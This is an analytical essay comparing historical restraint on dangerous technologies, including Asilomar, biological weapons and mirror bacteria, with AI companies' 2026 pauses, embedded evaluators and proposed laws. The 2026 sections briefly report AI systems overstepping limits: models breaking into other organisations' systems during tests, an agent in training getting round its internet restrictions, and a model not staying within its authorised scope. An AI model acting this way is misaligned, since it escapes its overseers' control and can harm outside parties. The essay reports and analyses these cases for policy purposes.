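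Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the future child can pass on. Most countries with a policy on it forbid it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Clinics can usually help couples avoid a genetic disease by screening embryos instead, so most people lose nothing because of these bans. Commercial interest has still grown, and in 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

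### A seven-month halt at Asilomar

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. New techniques soon made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

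Berg's group had no power to enforce the halt, but laboratories appear to have respected it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the halt with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. American guidelines later required some of the riskier experiments to use bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could therefore limit how far an organism spread without knowing how much damage it would do. Over the next few years they found no special hazard, and the government relaxed the rules.

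Asilomar shows that scientists can stop when they don't know the worst case. But they stopped for only seven months and could do other research in the meantime. They depended on public grants and the good opinion of their peers, and they had little money at stake, though that soon changed. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976. In early 1977, a university team in San Francisco that was racing others to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had certified it. The team destroyed the result and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

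It was a small breach, but it fits a claim in Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* that scientific rivals may restrain themselves while commercial rivals "rarely hold back". The article gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while trying to catch up with Airbus.

### A ban that nobody could check

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers thought that such weapons were unreliable, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that cheap germ weapons would mainly help poorer countries. The United States therefore gave up little. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it had no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain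 to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

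Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so one could estimate the harm from a single attack. Smallpox does spread, and according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union produced it by the tonne. Most countries had stopped vaccinating by about 1980, and a smallpox epidemic would have crossed the Soviet border. The leaders who approved this work may have trusted their own vaccines or assumed that nobody would use the weapon. Either way, the lack of a clear limit on the harm didn't deter them.

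Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The absence of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat without much risk. If Soviet leaders believed the Americans were cheating, it also did damage by leaving the United States unable to prove that it had stopped. Inspections would have been hard to design, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiators worked on an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American secrets without catching cheats.

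### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use the left-handed form of their building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. No such organism exists, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

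Some biologists used to think that this difference would make mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the hope that it would neither affect other organisms nor catch their infections, so people could use it for experiments and manufacturing isolated from the rest of nature. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) argued that the same difference could make mirror life dangerous. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article.

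They argue that an immune system may fail to recognise and attack a mirror bacterium, because living things recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The bacterium would have fewer usable nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *Microbial Primer* points out that a plant or animal would supply these along with warmth or shelter. Even a strain that made no toxins could therefore grow inside its host and become very dangerous. Outside a host, the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might have little effect on it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that engineers could enable it to digest more of the nutrients around it.

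Most antibiotics are handed too, so few would work against mirror bacteria. Drug companies might develop new ones for people, but WHO thinks nobody could protect all the other species at risk. The scientists say that countermeasures would prevent only "a fraction of the potentially immense harm" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). High-security laboratories don't solve the problem, because they have accidents and a single escape might be enough to cause that harm.

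If this is right, mirror bacteria lack all the usual bounds on harm. They could affect many species, spread by copying themselves and do permanent damage, and nobody can estimate the damage in advance. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* concedes that many of the risks are extrapolations and some can't be confirmed without making the organism. Physicists could argue that a collider was safe because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature, but nobody knows of a comparable natural test of mirror bacteria.

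Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. Research on individual mirror molecules could continue, which matters because they can make longer-lasting medicines. At least one drug built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids is already in use. Chemists can make the molecules without bacteria, so WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond scientific curiosity.

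Some of the authors did give up a research goal by holding back. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell before she changed her mind. But nobody could have finished the work soon. Two of the authors, writing in Think Global Health, estimated that the first mirror bacterium was 10 to 30 years away.

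### Where the matter stands in 2026

Institutions have responded quickly to the prospect of mirror life, which doesn't exist yet. According to ECOticias, two private funders have ruled out paying for research that tries to create mirror organisms: Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that international safeguards should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

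The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. The policy generally allows research done only on computers, and gives agencies until January 2027 to write detailed guidance.

No binding international ban on making mirror bacteria exists. The researchers who issued the 2024 warning believe that nobody is now trying to make them, according to The Biologist. WHO says early work towards them has begun, but the two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as such work. The tools are improving. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell of ordinary handedness from non-living parts, and it copied its genome and divided for a few generations. BBC Science Focus quotes the UN board's warning that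 continued progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" a mirror organism.

Scientists agree much less about which earlier steps to forbid. Some would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the machine that would let a cell build its own mirror proteins. Evans and colleagues (2025) complain that the original article contains little about where acceptable research ends. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, thinks mirror life is a distant prospect and is the main critic of restricting the molecular research. This dispute is harder to settle than the one over the organism because banning the earlier steps would give up something useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and discussing these enabling technologies further before regulating them.

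The restraint could still fail. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect that someone might make mirror life anyway because they reject the warnings, think they can control the organism or want it as a weapon. There would be few reliable early signs. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical test for mirror organisms, but a positive result would mean someone had already made one. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. A government can easily make this promise because the weapon would probably kill its own people and crops.

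### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people worried about AI have dismissed slowing it down too easily. According to Matuschak's notes on her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she complains that they treat a slowdown as impossible or not worth trying, yet find it normal to attempt something as ambitious as building superhuman AI.

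Her group has looked for precedents. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would mainly fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises:

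- Geoengineering would cool the Earth artificially. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked most of the research.
- Nuclear power has met national bans, as in Italy, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. They might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until ordinary trials had already led to approved vaccines.

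These figures are rough. The summary gives the toll for the COVID-19 trials as many thousands of lives, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives 100,000 to a million. The summary also describes some of this restraint as a mistake, so the cases show that people can hold back without showing that they were right to do so.

AI Impacts found that social norms were powerful, especially when regulations backed them. Regulators had a personal reason for caution, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Small scientific communities were very influential early on. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Restrictions on use also slowed development. For example, builders had fewer nuclear plants to learn from,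 so they had less chance to make the next ones cheaper.

The main doubt about these cases, which AI Impacts shares, is whether any single actor was tempted. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but no company can charge them for it. Any one actor might therefore have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The project also provides limited evidence about extinction, because its definition covers harm to other people, and extinction would also kill the person making the decision.

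In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts a wider range of cases as restraint, including long delays and abandoned projects. For example, Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study.

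Governments seem to have held back because of treaty commitments, public pressure or real concern about risk in only a few of these cases. In others, they dropped a project because it looked unworkable, it cost too much or its supporters lost a bureaucratic fight. Some explanations are also open to question. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation.

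Maas thinks historians undercount restraint because weapons that nobody built are less well known than those that were built, and people later assume they could never have worked. That is probably true. But a list of abandoned projects can also overcount restraint, because it will include many that nobody wanted very much.

### What predicts restraint

If open-ended harm were the best predictor of restraint, restraint should have held more often where people feared such harm than where they didn't. The next table compares open-ended harm with three other explanations. It lists the Biological Weapons Convention twice because the two main parties behaved differently. Several of the entries are judgement calls.

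| Case | Fear of open-ended harm | Little to give up | Good substitute | Easy detection | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | No | Only with inspectors | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | For most members | For protected allies | Partly | Mostly |
| Asilomar | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, for seven months |
| Biological weapons, United States | Yes | Yes | Nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
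| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Yes | Apparently not | Nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Montreal Protocol | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Yes | Embryo screening | No | Mostly |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes | Chemical synthesis | No | So far |

Fear of open-ended harm was present in both failures and absent from one of the clearest successes. Easy detection helped the Montreal Protocol, but scientists at Asilomar held back without it. The availability of substitutes fits the outcomes better, though the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons even though it had nuclear ones. Restraint worked in the rows where the technology was easy to give up and failed in the others. This explanation overlaps with substitutes, since a good substitute makes a technology easier to give up.

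The two governments in the biological weapons rows faced the same treaty, diseases and lack of inspections, so the size of the possible harm can't explain why one complied and the other cheated. Their views of the weapons' value and of each other's honesty might explain it.

Mirror bacteria provide some evidence that low commercial value alone doesn't explain restraint. They had little commercial value before 2024 too, yet scientists were working towards them. Then the scientists raised their estimate of the harm. They seem to have stopped out of fear, and stopping was easy because they gave up little by doing so. The same was true at Asilomar.

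In the two-state model from the previous section, the loss needed to deter racing depends heavily on the size of the prize. When a lone racer wins 100 and joint restraint brings each state 50, the shared loss must exceed 900 to remove the temptation to race. If the prize for racing alone were 60, a loss above 140 would be enough, and if it were 50, any loss would be. Making a technology less profitable can therefore deter racing as much as a much greater fear of disaster would, and it doesn't require anyone to agree about the worst case.

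### How far the record applies to AI

Whoever fills in a table like this already knows how each case ended. The entry for what Soviet leaders thought they would give up is mostly inferred from their decision to cheat, so its fit with the result is partly circular. There are also only seven cases. Restraint held at least partly in five of them, but seven tosses of a fair coin produce five or more heads 23% of the time.

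People also tend to study these cases because restraint was tried or because it worked. Maas's 160 candidates would be impressive out of 200 tempting and dangerous technologies, but not out of 20,000. Nobody has a list of all the technologies that could have been either pursued or resisted. AI Impacts names CFCs, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon as plausible cases of resisted temptation, but has not investigated them.

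Survivorship bias also affects the evidence on open-ended harms, as it did the collider safety argument that relied on the Earth's survival. The historical record can contain only successes, survivable failures and cases that are still open. Mirror bacteria are still an open case, and restraint on making them won't really be tested until someone is able to do so.

AI differs from the successful cases in ways that make restraint harder. Maas finds that states and companies have given up technologies more readily when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution was in charge, or when the public disliked the technology. AI companies have earned money from each generation of models and used it to build the next. AI Impacts expects them to capture more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could. It also notes that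 AI is no longer a small field in which a few respected scientists could establish a taboo.

Dangerous AI development may or may not be easy to detect. AI Impacts thinks the lessons of nuclear power will apply better if powerful AI needs large, easily tracked facilities. But a nuclear plant can be recognised early in its construction, while a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look like one that updates a search engine.

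AI would also need a higher standard of compliance. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a partial ban removes part of the danger. A single AI system might endanger the whole world, and AI Impacts warns that in that case, restraining AI as successfully as nuclear power would not be enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been useful even though four countries outside it have nuclear weapons. If any one of four AI projects could cause extinction, a treaty that stopped every project except those four would have failed.

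## How far have AI companies restrained themselves?

Restraint on other dangerous technologies mostly held where people gave up little, and AI companies have a lot to give up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and less than four months later Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

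Companies kept training models after the letter, though nobody released one clearly better than GPT-4 in the next six months. In May 2023, for example, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Outsiders can see a release, but they can't easily see whether a company is training a model, so someone who watched only product launches might have thought the letter had worked. Every pause since then has had the same problem.

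Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little about alignment by studying them. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He has a point about the experiments, but governments could also have used that pause to write laws and train inspectors, which didn't require better models.

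### Promises to stop later

Companies instead promised to stop later if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company promised not to move to a more dangerous level without stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google then wrote similar policies. A promise like this requires no sacrifice until a model reaches the threshold, and by then the company has more to lose by keeping it.

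Anthropic changed some of its promises before they came due. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 before fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but its policy still lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

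In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. That is a reasonable worry, but at most one company can have a significant lead at any time, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company adopted the same condition, usually none of them would have to pause.

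The new policy relied more on published risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the survey's size and wording made it weak evidence. The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

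### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in the year that Transformer published *The end of voluntary pauses*, so its headline was premature.

| Step | What the company gave up | Who could check | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of one kind of training, and a later start for its largest run | OpenAI | Anthropic paused some of its riskier training |
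| OpenAI's September pause | Training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI | Google announced Gemini 4 within a week |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Anyone | Google released more Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | The evaluators, within limits | OpenAI adopted a narrower version |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Anthropic | OpenAI proposed shared limits, but no delay |
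| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its newest model's help with some research | Anthropic | Too recent to say |

The attack on Hugging Face prompted the first of these pauses. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause, possibly the same one, in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had given its highest danger rating for cyberattacks.

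Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outside firms and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during such tests, so it had an immediate reason to stop the testing.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. It came after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI says it paused "at a real competitive cost", but its statement doesn't give a figure. A few days later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, Reuters reported, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Shelving the model was probably the clearest sacrifice of the year, because customers had expected it and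 didn't get it. But OpenAI had a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November.

### Who agreed to slow down

In late July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signatories. They did not call for a pause, but argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, as players in an assurance game do when they don't trust each other.

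Signing committed no company to anything, and the signatories disagreed about what they wanted. Axios reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI thought survival required a coordinated slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop on its own.

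In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would host embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

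Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express. He also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit to anything in the post. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind, headed by Demis Hassabis, supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

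These statements were a poor guide to what each company then did. Zuckerberg doubted the need for a general slowdown but reported a delay. Google's AI laboratory supported a slowdown, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a critical commentary, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Musk's company had released Grok 4.6 in August, a month before his post. Chinese developers also kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental one in August, and Xiaomi followed in September with one that VentureBeat described as the best that anyone could download.

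Anthropic also kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models followed in November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. METR found that Anthropic had also finished training two unreleased models between August and October. The releases don't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice to slow down, since it may have trained the models months earlier. But the two training runs are harder to reconcile with that advice.

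### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could make a pause easier to verify, because someone who works inside a company and has access to its systems can check whether a training run has stopped. Companies had already given METR access for shorter periods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

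Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, in The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

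Later that month Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

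OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR is studying bad behaviour in one large reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
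- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but says it falls far short of Altman's promise. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of embedding them. They therefore couldn't confirm that OpenAI had kept to a pause.

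In a separate project, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to take much of the analysis on trust.

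Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't test either.

Even with good access, evaluators can't stop a company or make it act on their findings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

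The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't provide that power either. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, and the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when announcing the four assessments, so it has had some effect. It may also have given OpenAI a less demanding standard to meet than Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access.

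### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security work hadn't progressed enough. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to that work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

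Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so six weeks of progress adds about 1.7 points (15 × 6/52). For comparison, the best score rose 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9 times, as METR estimates from the company's own version of the index, six weeks adds about 3.3 points. The actual loss is probably lower, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay and the January run can use its discoveries.

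Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and it is substantial compared with the companies' leads. It could use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or 12% to 23% of the 6-to-12-month lead he thinks American companies usually have over Chinese ones. But he also wrote that safety research could make good use of an extra year or two, and six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that.

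Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors.

The wait delays Anthropic's research only a little as long as each model is only slightly more useful than the last, because researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose the old model makes them 1.8 times as productive as they would be without AI and the new one makes them twice as productive. In 14 days with the old model, they do 25.2 days' worth of unaided work instead of 28, a difference they could make up in 1.4 days with the new model. If the old model made them twice as productive and the new one ten times, the same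 wait would set them back 11.2 days.

A waiting period also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. METR found that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so the 14-day rule is unlikely to slow it much at present, whereas a 90-day rule would. The 14-day rule would matter more if AI systems began replacing each other every few days. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company is known to check whether it waits.

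### Why they held back

Amodei and Altman say they are slowing down because they think the danger is real. Critics suspect the two men of trying to promote their companies, avoid stricter regulation or burden smaller competitors. More than one of these explanations could be true.

Publicity is the easiest motive to suspect at Anthropic, because the September essay appeared while the company was preparing to list its shares and the November essay came 11 days after the listing. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October filing as a risk to investors, so it wasn't news by November. The disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought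 of the delay.

Fear of legal trouble explains OpenAI's behavior better. The company announced its four assessments after California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged losses of control. Amodei has asked for binding laws, so he can't be trying to avoid all regulation, but he may want to influence them. Tech Trenches cites press reports that Anthropic was privately promoting a draft bill in October. The draft would have overridden some state safety rules, but Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law.

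The same commentator argues that Anthropic could easily cope with mandatory testing and long waits, while a company still trying to reach the frontier would struggle. That is probably true, and a leading company also benefits if nobody can overtake it quickly. But a limit on using AI to build AI would most restrict the companies that do it most, including Anthropic.

The best evidence of conviction is restraint that began before the incidents of July. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. This is his own account, but a four-month delay gives up much more than a six-week one. Most of the later steps required so little sacrifice that a company could have taken them for any of these reasons. A long delay would be stronger evidence if a rival were using it to overtake the company.

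### Why companies can't simply agree

OpenAI says that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. An agreement among developers would help, and the paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes one in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research, the other developers hear about it and pause related work, and nobody resumes until they have adequate precautions. In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and public pressure is the only incentive.

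American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on stronger restraints. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three AI companies agreed to release nothing new before June, their customers would have to wait for better products, much as they would if a cartel limited output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American car makers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the car makers settled.

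A good motive might not be a defence under antitrust law if AI companies agree to restrain themselves. An American society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is unsafe. A court might be more likely to accept a shared testing standard than an agreed halt, but no company can be sure of that, and losing such a case can be very expensive.

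Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or it could impose the same limit on every company so that they wouldn't need a private agreement. But antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down on its own, so it can't explain why the pauses of 2026 were so short.

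## Could laws and international agreements make restraint hold?

A law can set the same limit for every company in a country, so a careful company can obey it without falling behind its domestic rivals. But national laws don't bind companies abroad, so lasting limits on frontier AI would also need agreements between governments. By early December 2026, most AI laws required companies to disclose risks rather than stop, and no government had adopted the most detailed plan for an international limit.

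### Amodei's five principles

In the November 2026 essay that announced Anthropic's six-week delay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test the most advanced models, and the government could block a model that it judged unsafe.
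3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with nearly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. Companies could not train or deploy more capable models unless their safeguards had improved to match.

The last part would let the government stop a model before it exists. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies would be liable for harm even if they followed all the new rules.

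The most specific proposal is the waiting period, which might start at 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", in a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor so that each round of fission doesn't set off a larger one. The wait would similarly stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. Amodei thinks models can't yet build their successors without human help but could "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

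Even a 90-day wait, which would allow about four rounds a year, wouldn't limit how much each new model helps researchers. If each one doubled their productivity, they would be 16 times as productive after four rounds. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The agency could lengthen the wait as the gains grew, so the strength of the rule would depend on whoever ran the agency.

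The rule would apply only to a model with substantially greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Ten successive 5% improvements compound to a 63% gain. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

Other critics doubt that anyone could judge the safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators don't know how to predict a model's dangers. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". thezvi thinks companies could easily game the risk assessments, noting that Anthropic already wrote a safety framework, separate from its main policy, to satisfy California's SB 53.

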